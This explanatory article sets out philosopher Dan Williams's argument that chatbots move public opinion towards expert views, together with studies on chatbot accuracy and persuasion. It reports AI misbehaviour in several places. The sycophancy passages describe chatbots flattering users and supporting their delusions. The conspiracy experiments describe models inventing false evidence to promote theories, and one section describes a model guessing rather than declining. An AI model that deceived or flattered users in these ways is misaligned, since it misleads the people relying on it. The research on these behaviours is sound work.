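# Dan Williams on large language models and democratic public knowledge

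## Williams's earlier view of misinformation and social media

Dan Williams is an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Sussex who studies why people hold the beliefs they do, including political ideologies, religious beliefs and self-deceptions. In March 2026, he argued in *Conspicuous Cognition*, his newsletter for a general audience, that large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini shift influence over public opinion back towards experts. That argument presupposes a view of public opinion he had developed over several years of writing about partisan media and then social media. On this view, most people who hold false political beliefs do so because they wanted to believe something of the kind and somebody supplied the reasons, not because they were tricked.

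### The marketplace of rationalizations

Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, starts with the consumers of misinformation, whereas other accounts often start with a propagandist who puts out a falsehood that the public believes. Economists have usually treated beliefs as tools, valuable because accurate information leads to better decisions. But people also value beliefs that comfort them or show their friends that they are on the same side. In politics, being wrong often does the believer little harm, since one person can do almost nothing about the matters in question.

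People cannot believe something merely by deciding to, however. No sum of money would make a person believe that the moon is made of cheese. People need reasons that seem good to them, and Williams calls this need the rationalization constraint. A rationalization, in his usage, is information created or selected to support a belief that people want to hold for reasons other than its truth. An addict who doesn't want to admit to a drug problem has to find rationalizations alone. But when millions of people want to believe the same thing, others can make a living by supplying rationalizations, and they compete for money, attention and prestige.

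American newspapers are an example of this. Partisan readers would like to think badly of the other party's politicians. Puglisi and Snyder, whom Williams cites, found that papers with Democratic audiences covered Republican scandals significantly more than papers with Republican audiences did, and that the reverse held for Democratic scandals. The stories may all be true. In return for a subscription, or for attention that the paper sells to advertisers, readers get a steady supply of evidence for a conclusion they had already reached. Editors need not see their business this way and will normally describe their product as impartial news.

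This is why Williams thinks that a focus on misinformation misses much of the problem. Readers cannot use a story they know to be false to justify anything, and selection and emphasis usually provide better justifications. Outright falsehoods appeal mainly to people who distrust whoever would correct them, and some producers encourage that distrust. The radio host Rush Limbaugh, for example, attacked government, academia, science and the media as the "Four Corners of Deceit". In a 2022 post for the LSE Impact Blog, Williams used the theory to explain why so many people are so badly misinformed if they are wary of deception and strictly false claims make up little of what they read. He argues there, and in Nautilus' *What Is Misinformation Doing to Us*, that people check their sources carefully only when they want accurate beliefs.

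Some of this has a more innocent explanation, since it can be sensible to trust a newspaper whose outlook matches what one already has reason to think. Williams concedes this but cites findings that it does not explain well. Some partisans will pay to avoid hearing the other side's arguments. Republican voters largely went along when their party changed its positions on trade and foreign policy under Donald Trump, while right-wing media kept telling them that the Democrats were a threat. This suggests that they cared more about the threat than about the policies. And when fact-checkers convinced partisans that a claim favourable to their party was false, their support for the party did not fall. All this evidence fits the theory, but it comes mostly from American partisans, and none of it directly measures a market in rationalizations. Williams calls the article speculative and asks for more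 research.

### Social media as a democratising technology

He gives demand the same priority in his writing on social media. According to the standard account, platforms such as Facebook and YouTube make money by holding people's attention, so their algorithms promote whatever keeps users scrolling. This tends to be sensational, divisive content that agrees with what users already think. Users absorb it, which leads to more misinformation and more support for right-wing populism, a politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. If this account is right, a better algorithm would solve much of the problem.

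*Is Social Media Destroying Democracy—Or Giving It to Us Good and Hard?* (2025), which the journal Public Seminar republished from Williams's newsletter, focuses mainly on how social media weakened gatekeepers, the editors, broadcasters, officials and academics who decided which views reached a large audience. Before the internet, gatekeepers shut out most people who wanted to speak, along with ideas that large audiences would have liked to hear. Social media weakened both barriers. Williams therefore calls it a democratising technology, meaning that it moves influence from experts and gatekeepers to the wider public, whatever the quality of the result. He does not mean the term as praise. The essay's title borrows from H.L. Mencken's joke that democracy gives ordinary people what they ask for, "good and hard", and Williams thinks that gatekeepers often had good reason to exclude the people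 and ideas they did.

His case rests heavily on two bodies of research. Joe Uscinski and colleagues ran four separate analyses and found no systematic evidence that belief in conspiracy theories had grown over time. If belief has not grown, educated users who are shocked by conspiracy theories online are mostly discovering what other people already thought. Laurenz Guenther documents a wide gap between politicians and voters in many Western countries on subjects such as immigration and crime. Across Europe, the average voter differs from the average member of parliament as much as the average conservative member differs from the average socialist one. Williams infers that media run by people with elite opinions neglected the voters' views, and that right-wing populists gained when these gatekeepers lost control. Once many people expressed those views in public, politicians and other voters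 learned how common they were.

Williams still accepts a fair amount of the standard account. He agrees that platforms reward low-quality content and that their design makes popular material worse than it would otherwise be. In *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he adds that platforms may speed up worrying trends, amplify fringe voices and help radicalise people. But he disagrees about which cause matters most. He argues that bad content gets attention because it suits what many people already believe, so a public with different tastes would get a very different feed from the same algorithm. He also does not think the loss of gatekeepers was all bad, and says social media has made his own reading better and more varied.

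Two of Williams's claims are in some tension. To show that false content online does limited harm, he cites a review by Ceren Budak and colleagues, who found that most people see little of it and that a narrow fringe seeks it out. To explain populism, he says that social media gives a platform to popular ideas. Both claims can be true if the fringe is reading about demons and secret plots while a much larger public holds ordinary conservative views on immigration. But in the gatekeeping essay, Williams often groups both kinds of ideas together as "popular ideas", and the removal of gatekeepers may have affected them quite differently.

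### The experiments and the rebuttal

The strongest evidence against the standard account comes from experiments that academics carried out with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. One experiment reduced how much Facebook users saw from like-minded sources, another replaced the algorithmic feed on both platforms with one that showed the newest posts first, and a third removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. People with the chronological feed spent significantly less time on the platforms, and people without reshared posts saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. Yet the researchers detected no meaningful change in political attitudes or polarisation. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and their colleagues also had a random subset of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users deactivate their accounts for the six weeks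 before the vote. The effects on polarisation and on views of the election's legitimacy were close to zero.

Williams notes that between 1996 and 2016, polarisation in the United States rose most among older people, who used social media least. In a study of twelve OECD countries over four decades, hostility towards opposing parties fell in half of them, even though social media spread there too. He also lists the experiments' weaknesses. They covered two platforms for about three months at most, and took place after Meta had already changed its moderation and design. An earlier experiment found that polarisation fell slightly when people left Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterms.

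Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, thinks the weaknesses are more serious than that. He argues that results about Instagram in 2020 were already historical when they appeared in 2023, and that nobody can repeat the studies to find out whether they still hold. The experiments also could not measure general equilibrium effects, which appear only when everybody's situation changes at once. A person who leaves Facebook for six weeks still lives among friends, journalists and politicians who use it. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes a related criticism, that many studies yield only broad findings such as the average effect of deactivation. It proposes combining experiments at a relevant scale with observational data and models of how the effects come about.

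This problem affects Williams's own explanation as well as his use of the experiments. If social media changed politics by revealing to everyone how popular certain views were, that effect would also be society-wide, and an experiment on individual users would miss it. The experiments do count against the idea that a feed changes people's politics within a few weeks. But Williams has to rely on opinion gaps and timing to support the claim that the end of gatekeeping changed politics, and these are much weaker evidence.

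Nathan Witkin's *The Case Against Social Media Is Stronger Than You Think* (also circulated as *The Case Against Social Media is Stronger Than Commonly Acknowledged*) appeared in the Substack magazine Arachne in 2025. It answers two essays by Williams, *Scapegoating the Algorithm* and *The Case Against Social Media is Weaker Than You Think*, the second of which was published in July. Williams argues that critics have considerably overstated the epistemic and political case against social media, while Witkin thinks they have, if anything, understated it. Williams does not mention Witkin in his later gatekeeping essay, published in October, where he repeats that scientific studies give the standard account little support.

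### AI-based disinformation and elections

Williams had already applied the same ideas to AI at the beginning of 2024. The World Economic Forum had just ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk of the next two years, based on a survey of some 1,500 experts and policy makers. People feared deepfakes (realistic but fake images, audio and video), automated propaganda accounts, and messages tailored to each voter. In an essay on AI-based disinformation for his newsletter, Williams gave four reasons to think these fears were greatly overstated, at least for Western democracies.

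Williams began by rejecting the premise that online disinformation had already done great damage, which AI would multiply. He argues that there is no systematic evidence that false beliefs are more common than they used to be, that most people who follow the news at all get it from mainstream outlets, and that the minority who consume a lot of extreme material mostly held extreme views beforehand.

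Next, he argued that persuasion is very hard. People tend to reject claims that clash with what they believe, and they listen mainly to sources they trust. Outside the laboratory, they also choose what to read. When a message does persuade someone, the effect often fades. For example, someone who reads on Twitter that the Pope has endorsed Trump will drop the idea once the BBC fails to confirm it. Even when people change their beliefs, they rarely change their votes. Williams asked an acquaintance who was worried about AI and elections whether she expected AI to dupe her into voting for the Conservatives, a party she hates, and she saw his point.

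His third reason is that an audience is hard to win. The median YouTube video has no likes, no comments and forty views. A propagandist with a brilliant AI system would still have to draw people away from established outlets, then keep their trust while competitors tried to expose the lies. People who dislike the establishment already have plenty of material to choose from, so new material would mostly reach those who agree with it.

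Finally, governments, large companies and mainstream media will have better AI than their opponents. Williams noted that it was easy to get GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to argue for vaccines but very hard to get it to argue against them. He took this to suggest a different danger, raised earlier by the blogger Scott Alexander, that AI might entrench establishment opinion and drown out dissent. The argument is weaker where the people in power spread the falsehoods themselves, and Williams says in *Scapegoating the Algorithm* that Trump and other Republican leaders do so with a brazenness that seems unprecedented in recent American politics.

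Only the second reason is entirely about the difficulty of persuasion. The first partly depends on that difficulty, because Williams assumes that extreme material reinforces its readers' views and converts few others. The third is about reach, and even irresistible propaganda has no effect if nobody reads it. The fourth becomes more important as AI becomes more persuasive. So experiments in which chatbots change people's political opinions could undermine the first two reasons but have little bearing on the others. However, the point about reach applies to strangers trying to get a voter's attention. It is much weaker for chatbots that voters choose to consult, which are the kind Williams's later thesis is about.

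The 2024 elections gave these predictions a first test. Shortly before the US vote, the Atlantic Council (2024) reported that few deepfakes had had the impact observers feared and that people treated most of them more like memes than like evidence. Foreign governments did try to use AI, and the Russian operation Doppelganger promoted some of its websites with AI-generated advertisements. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed that year's evidence for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* they conclude that people had overestimated AI's influence on the results. They argue that mass persuasion is difficult, that the right voters are hard to reach, and that AI-driven microtargeting has limited effectiveness. The 2024 record supports Williams's forecast, but Simon and Altay's agreement is not independent support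 for his theory, because their reasons are close to his and his essay cites earlier work they did with Hugo Mercier.

It says less about the US midterms of November 2026, when campaigns and foreign governments had far stronger models. A lack of visible deepfake scandals would not settle the matter either. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon still thinks AI is unlikely to significantly shape election results in the near future, but he warns of a steady erosion of trust in institutions. That damage could build up over many elections without deciding any one of them.

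## His argument that language models shift influence towards experts

Williams had already argued that social media is a democratising technology. In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, published on 3 March 2026, he claims that LLMs do roughly the opposite. He calls them "a kind of anti-social media" and a technocratising force, meaning that they move influence over public opinion back towards experts. The linguistics blog Language Log credits him with the word "technocratising" in *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

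His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI companies compete to sell accurate, expert-level help, and they face legal and reputational costs if their models produce dangerous falsehoods. Their models therefore lean towards expert opinion.
2. A model can answer the particular question a person has, and then each doubt that follows, for as long as the person keeps asking.
3. It does so politely, without the condescension and the threat to status that make people resist human experts.
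4. Therefore, many people will absorb more expert opinion than they did before.

Commercial incentives explain why language models would shift influence towards experts, and the models' patience and politeness explain why that influence might be stronger than any human experts have had. The conclusion also depends on many people asking chatbots about public affairs, and on what they would have consulted otherwise. Someone who asks Claude instead of scrolling through TikTok will probably get more expert opinion, but someone who would otherwise have asked a doctor may not.

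### Why companies would want accurate models

A social media company can earn more from flat-Earth videos than from a lecture on astrophysics, as Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) notes. Companies that sell LLMs, however, want customers who need work done. A law firm will not pay for a model that gets case law badly wrong, and much the same is true of banks and consultancies. To serve them, a company has to build a model that can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones and reason from evidence.

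Williams applies this to the public at large. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026), a column for South Africa's Financial Mail, quotes the central passage. Williams thinks AI companies have two reasons to avoid highly partisan, ideological or misinformative output. They hope for huge profits from putting "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands", and they face legal and reputational risks if their systems produce dangerous or demonstrably false information.

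This is hard to reconcile with his own theory of rationalizations, which seems to imply that chatbot users, like newspaper readers, would pay for evidence that supports what they already want to believe. Part of the answer is that a company sells much the same model to everybody. Vox concedes that OpenAI or Anthropic could in principle build models that are rigorous at work and flattering at home, but holds that it is difficult to add political bias without making a model less useful. It cites Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, which called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025 after a misguided update. That episode shows that a crude intervention can go badly wrong, but it is weak evidence that a subtle one would.

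The legal risk also supports the argument less than it first appears to. A company may have to pay damages for a demonstrable falsehood, but it would face few lawsuits over a chatbot that misled people as partisan newspapers do, with a slanted choice of true statements. The argument therefore depends mostly on companies' wish to sell competent help, which is strongest where customers can check the result. A programmer soon finds out whether code runs, but nobody gets comparable feedback on an answer about whether immigration lowers wages.

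Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, object that a free product funded by advertising makes money by capturing users' attention, as social media does. Vox likewise imagines a company that is losing the race for business customers and decides to make its chatbot as engaging and agreeable as possible. So the incentive argument is fairly strong for companies that earn their money from business customers, but much weaker for a free chatbot with advertisements, which is probably the kind that people with little interest in politics will use.

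### A parent's question about a vaccine

Williams's example is the supposed link between vaccines and autism. Suppose a parent whose one-year-old is due the MMR vaccine, against measles, mumps and rubella, has heard that it causes autism.

On social media, the parent may come across a video of a mother whose son stopped talking a few weeks after the injection. Other parents tell similar stories in the comments, and if the parent watches to the end, the platform will probably show more videos like it. The stories may well be true, but the people telling them have no reason to mention the many children who had the injection and were fine.

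A doctor knows the evidence much better but may have only ten minutes. The doctor can say that the vaccine is safe, but might not know the particular claim the parent has read. If the doctor seems impatient or seems to think the question is stupid, the parent may stop asking and go home unconvinced.

The parent could also ask a chatbot at eleven at night. Its maker has commercial reasons to build a model that follows medical opinion, so it replies that there is no good evidence of a link. When the parent asks about the boy in the video, the chatbot explains that signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children get this vaccine, so some cases will follow the injection by coincidence. It adds that large studies have found autism no more common among vaccinated children. If the parent asks about mercury, it replies that the MMR vaccine never contained the mercury-based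 preservative that people worry about. The parent can keep asking questions for an hour. As Vox points out, such conversations are generally private, so the parent can concede a point without losing face.

The parent might still not book the appointment. In *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, an October 2024 interview on Hear This Idea, Williams said that people often accept a correction to one claim about vaccines without changing their view of vaccines, and that changing what they do is even harder.

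This example depends on the chatbot starting from the medical consensus. A model built to please its users could confirm the parent's fears just as patiently and courteously. The example also favours Williams because a parent has a strong reason to want the truth, since a mistake could harm their child. On his own account, voters usually have no such reason. One would therefore expect chatbots to change opinions more on vaccines than on, for example, the record of a president whom the user loves or hates.

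### Expert influence and epistemic convergence

Williams builds on an argument by the journalist Dylan Matthews, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. Matthews had already quoted Williams's remark that social media democratised information while LLMs "technocratise" it. But Matthews's main claim, in *Pro-social media*, is that LLMs promote epistemic convergence, meaning that they bring people's views of the facts closer together, whether or not the shared view is true.

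His main example of a converging medium is American network television. In the mid-1960s, nine in ten televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three newscasts. With so few competitors, no network gained much by standing out, and all three relied heavily on official sources. The printing press had the opposite effect in sixteenth-century Europe. It spread Protestant ideas and let scholars compare texts and see where they contradicted each other.

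Matthews expects LLMs to work more like television. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, users of X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she hadn't, contradicting its owner, Musk. Matthews says that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave similar answers because companies train them on very similar text. Social media feeds differ between users, whereas a model behaves basically the same way for everyone until a user gives it context. He also cites an internal OpenAI study which found that about half of ChatGPT use is asking for information rather than producing text or completing a task.

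Convergence concerns how far people's beliefs differ from one another, which is separate from Williams's claim about how much experts shape those beliefs. The two are easy to conflate, as John Burn-Murdoch does in a Financial Times article, quoted by Language Log, that describes some media as both democratising and polarising and others as favouring elites and experts.

Suppose all hundred residents of a town believe a false rumour about the water supply. Fifty of them ask a chatbot, learn what the engineers think, and drop the rumour. Experts have gained influence, but residents who used to agree are now evenly divided. The same could happen to a whole country if only people who already trusted experts took their questions to chatbots. People could also come to agree without experts gaining influence. If an authoritarian government forced every chatbot to repeat its official version of history,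 citizens would come to agree with one another while historians lost influence.

Matthews does not assume that convergence is good. He notes that television news made dominant views hard to challenge, and recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were protesting against segregation in the American South. His account of television also suggests that convergence depends on having few competitors, since three networks had little to gain from being different, but a channel competing with dozens of others can profit from it. He does not apply this condition to AI. If many companies come to sell capable chatbots, some may profit from selling a partisan one, which would count against Williams's prediction as well as Matthews's.

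Matthews is most concerned about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In extreme cases, chatbots have supported users' delusions. He is inclined to think this happens to a minority of users, after they have given the model a lot of context, and that the risk of paying large damages will push companies to train models not to do it. He admits he doesn't know this.

### Lippmann's intelligence bureaus

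Williams compares LLMs with a proposal by Walter Lippmann, the American journalist and social theorist. About a century ago, Lippmann argued that the modern world was too vast for anyone to understand first-hand. He wanted societies to set up "intelligence bureaus", where specialists would use scientific methods to assemble the facts and explain them to policymakers and citizens. The idea was openly elitist, and Lippmann called the public a "bewildered herd".

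According to Hvylya, Williams thinks Western countries partly followed this plan after the Second World War, when civil services and science agencies expanded and journalism became more professional. He calls the period a golden age of technocracy, with all the problems that human technocrats bring. Social media then weakened the arrangement. In his view, profit-seeking companies are now realising Lippmann's vision "in a form he could never have imagined".

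The comparison works well for explaining, since a chatbot can answer every citizen's questions individually, which no government office could have done. It is weaker for finding things out, because Lippmann's specialists would have gathered the facts themselves, while a chatbot mostly passes on what reporters, statisticians and scientists have found. Vox warns that chatbots are already taking revenue from news organisations, which will then produce fewer verified reports for the models to draw on. If that continues, LLMs could increase the influence of expert knowledge while reducing its supply.

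Ownership is another difference. Roper complains that AI companies have even less interest in speaking truth to power than the media owners they are replacing. Williams accepts that the classic objections to Lippmann, that experts make mistakes and that democracies benefit from open disagreement, apply to LLMs too.

### How the argument developed

In the October 2024 interview, Williams was already recommending Lippmann's book *Public Opinion*, and said he was somewhat obsessed with it. He also argued that people underrate patient, rational persuasion. He suggested that they seldom try it partly because it is unpleasant for the persuader, and mentioned the hostile responses to his own essays. The host asked whether AI might do the persuading instead, and Williams agreed that this was promising, since an LLM doesn't have to put up with the unpleasantness. By 2026 he was emphasizing the discomfort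 of the person being persuaded, who feels talked down to.

The 2024 version did not explain which beliefs LLMs would persuade people to hold. Williams told Hear This Idea that LLMs would probably be as good at arguing for false beliefs as for true ones, and that the outcome would depend on which conclusions the systems tended to support. He had no confident view on whether AI would fragment the public. He found the models of the time useful as "a kind of mediocre research assistant", and his biggest worry was that elites would use AI to lock in establishment narratives. The argument from commercial incentives adds a reason to expect that models will usually argue for what experts believe.

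Williams came close to the full thesis in January 2026, near the end of *Misinformation, Social Media, and Deepfakes* (Williams, Shevlin and Altay 2026), an episode of his podcast with the philosopher Henry Shevlin and the misinformation researcher Sacha Altay. He says the "boring truth" about LLMs is that they improve people's access to factual, evidence-based information. He thinks an answer from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on any political issue is much better than what the average voter, pundit or politician would say. Altay similarly argues that although LLMs sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, people also hear confident falsehoods from each other, on social media and on television. He thinks LLMs would compare pretty well with these sources.

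Earlier in the same conversation, Williams had raised the opposite worry, that a clever assistant that can construct arguments on demand might help Holocaust deniers more than people who defend the truth about the Holocaust. The defenders already have excellent evidence and skilled historians, which the deniers lack. Altay replied that those who want to inform the public generally have more money and enjoy more trust. Based on Williams's later argument, one could also answer that the leading companies don't want to sell such a service, but this wouldn't stop anyone who could get a capable model without the companies' restrictions.

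In the podcast, Williams also criticises misinformation researchers who treat media bias as a technical question, as if one could objectively measure how slanted the New York Times is. He thinks disputes over which facts deserve attention belong to politics, not science. This view makes his thesis harder to state, because it leaves unclear by what standard a chatbot's answer on "any political issue" is better than a pundit's. The claim is easiest to defend for the factual part of an answer, such as how crime rates have changed over ten years. It is much harder to defend for the choice of which facts to include, and there may be no expert consensus on that for a model to follow.

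### The limits Williams sets

Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative". Hvylya reports that he claims only that LLMs will have a technocratising effect "at the margin", though he thinks it could matter a great deal there. Communication technologies have moderate effects compared with deeper political and economic forces. He thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would very likely do much more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in the information environment.

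He also stresses that most people pay little attention to politics. On the January podcast, Altay said that political and civic content makes up less than 3 per cent of what people see on Facebook, and that studies that recorded people's phone screens during the last US presidential election found that they saw content about Donald Trump for less than three seconds a day. These are averages, and a small minority sees far more. Still, people who scroll past politics on Facebook may not be eager to discuss it with a chatbot. Vox suggests that LLMs might help those who actively look for the truth, while automated propaganda confuses the larger number who absorb whatever is around them.

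There is another reason to doubt that LLMs could simply undo what social media did. On Williams's account, social media had its effect largely by making unfashionable opinions visible. A private conversation with a chatbot does not do this, because even if it changes someone's mind, nobody else finds out. Grok's replies on X are an exception, since other users can read them. But LLMs would mostly have to persuade people one at a time, which Williams has long considered difficult.

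According to Hvylya, Williams says that the strongest influence on his belief is "simply my extensive use of LLMs", together with his own comparisons between their answers and other sources. This is some evidence, because a philosopher who studies misinformation is better placed than most people to notice a bad answer. But he probably asks different questions from most users, and asks them more carefully. As he told his podcast listeners, people who follow politics closely are extremely unrepresentative of everyone else.

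## Evidence on accuracy, persuasion and use

Journalists and researchers have tested several of Williams's premises. They have found that chatbots are fairly accurate on well-documented facts and can change people's minds. However, chatbots can also make people's beliefs less accurate, and relatively few people use them to follow the news.

### How accurate the answers are

In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions to the six chatbots that Americans use most, about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since the previous December. Half of the questions were neutral and half assumed the falsehood was true. For example, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot rejected the premise. According to NPR's *We tested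 how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time and left falsehoods entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. That comparison supports Williams, since without chatbots, people checking a rumour would probably use a search engine.

A stricter test gave worse results. Researchers at Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), and 90 per cent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The two tests are compatible because NPR checked only whether a chatbot got the central claim right, and an answer can correct a rumour and still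 get a date wrong. The 90 per cent figure is harder to interpret because it depends on what Forum AI counts as bias.

Chatbots that search the web also depend on what they find there. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when there are many doubtful sources and few reliable ones. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, an election site that one man runs with AI and designed to influence chatbots. When the Washington Post tested chatbots before the midterms, ChatGPT cited the site in 22 per cent of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 per cent. Claude at first cited established voter guides from nonprofits, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. Citing an obscure site doesn't make an answer false, but Williams expects models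 to favour expert sources, and the Ballot Brief had no established reputation.

Models also differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It calculates the share of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting was 59 per cent, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm's published ranking gives rates of 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

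GPT-6.2 Astra's 59 per cent is the number of questions it got wrong as a share of those it either got wrong or declined, not of all the questions. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16, its rate is 24 out of 40, or 60 per cent, although only 24 of its 100 responses were false. Even 24 per cent would overstate the errors in everyday use, because the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) uses only questions that leading models find hard, and models must answer them without tools or documents. A question about vaccines and autism is much easier because so many reliable sources discuss it.

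The figures raise a problem for the argument from commercial incentives. If confident errors drove many customers away, one would expect competing companies to have trained models that guess about equally rarely. But GPT-6.2 Astra came second in the firm's overall ranking and second for factual knowledge while guessing far more often than Google's models. A company can evidently sell a very capable model that often guesses instead of declining to answer.

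### Whether everyone gets the same answer

In a Financial Times analysis published on 28 March 2026, the journalist John Burn-Murdoch tried to estimate how chatbots would affect political opinion. He took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political views, and had chatbots discuss each topic several times with simulated users, who were also LLMs. Half of the simulated users had personas drawn from real respondents' beliefs, and the rest had no political background. To match users to chatbots realistically, he also used YouGov data on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

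Hvylya reports that, on average, all the chatbots moved users away from the extremes. Grok pulled them towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. Burn-Murdoch says this held even when the chatbots knew a user's political leanings, so sycophancy did not cancel the effect.

But no voters took part in Burn-Murdoch's analysis. James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion by giving 80 per cent weight to the starting opinion and 20 per cent to the chatbot's response. If a user starts at 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the chatbot's answer is at 50, the user ends up at 82. This formula moves users towards the centre whenever the chatbot is more moderate than they are. Burn-Murdoch therefore assumed the size of the effect, and Rosen-Birch argues that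 the persuasion experiment cited for it does not justify a universal 20 per cent shift.

The simulation is more informative about the chatbots than about the public. It suggests that the chatbots usually give committed partisans answers that are more moderate than the partisans' own views. This is some evidence for Matthews's claim about convergence, but less for Williams's claim about experts, because the moderate position on a question such as gun control is not necessarily the expert one. If conservatives choose Grok while liberals choose ChatGPT, both groups might become more moderate without arriving at the same views.

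Rosen-Birch also objects that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy. That isn't quite fair, since Burn-Murdoch included runs with personas. But a persona is a weak test of sycophancy, because a real user may argue for an hour or return to the same subject for months. *AI Pandering* (2026) points out that chatbots, unlike search engines, adapt their answers to earlier turns in a conversation, so they can fit information to a user's beliefs. When NPR asked leading questions, chatbots usually resisted a single false premise, which is encouraging but much easier than resisting a user who keeps pushing.

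Other tests found differences between models. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which Stephanie Brandl and two colleagues asked models to take positions on statements from Danish voting-advice tests. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims favouring China 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. Even one model's answers can vary with the language of the question. NPR describes a study in Nature in which researchers got more favourable answers about China's government when they asked in Chinese than when they asked in English.

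### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs is a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, then discussed it over three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it. Rand told Hendrix (2024), in *Using AI to Engage People about Conspiracy Beliefs*, that belief fell by about 20 per cent and that a quarter of the believers finished below the midpoint of the belief scale. The effects lasted for months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated all but one as true.

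This is close to what Williams has in mind, but it leaves open whether people changed their minds because the model was right or because it argued well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* by having models argue both sides. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. Participants could send up to ten messages.

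The first experiment (1,092 people) used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second (814) used the standard version. In the third (818), the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth (1,272) compared four newer models. In every experiment except the third, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The average changes in belief, in points, were as follows:

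| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The truth therefore had no consistent advantage, even though an automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories in the first three experiments as false. The researchers' explanation is that people respond to statements that look like facts, and cannot check them during a conversation. When standard GPT-4o argued for a theory, about 23 per cent of its checkable claims were false, compared with under 5 per cent when it argued against one, yet participants found its arguments for conspiracy theories stronger than its arguments against them.

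The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by roughly two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against one almost unchanged. In about 15 per cent of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it did not. Often it began setting out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and participants' belief then fell by 14 points on average. When it did make the case, it was less convincing than it had been without the instruction. But it could still mislead with true statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as partisan newspapers do in Williams's theory of rationalizations. The researchers did not register this third experiment in advance and call its results exploratory.

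GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories even without such an instruction. It usually argued against them instead, and belief in them fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. This shows that a company can build a model that strongly favours the truth. But Claude, Gemini and Grok did not behave this way when the researchers asked them to mislead, so commercial incentives will not necessarily produce such a model.

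These results fit Williams's 2024 remark that LLMs would probably argue equally well for true and false beliefs. Any shift towards expert opinion therefore has to come from how companies train their models and what users ask of them. Ordinary users rarely tell a chatbot to invent evidence for a conspiracy theory, so the experiments are a better guide to what a propagandist could do than to what happens by default.

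The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it. A second conversation that corrected the false claims also lowered people's belief to below its starting level. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after talking to the chatbot. After it argued against their theory, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22. Arguments in favour had much smaller effects on posting. If people behave this way outside an experiment, private conversations with chatbots could affect what others see. That would partly answer the objection that nobody else finds out when a chatbot changes someone's mind.

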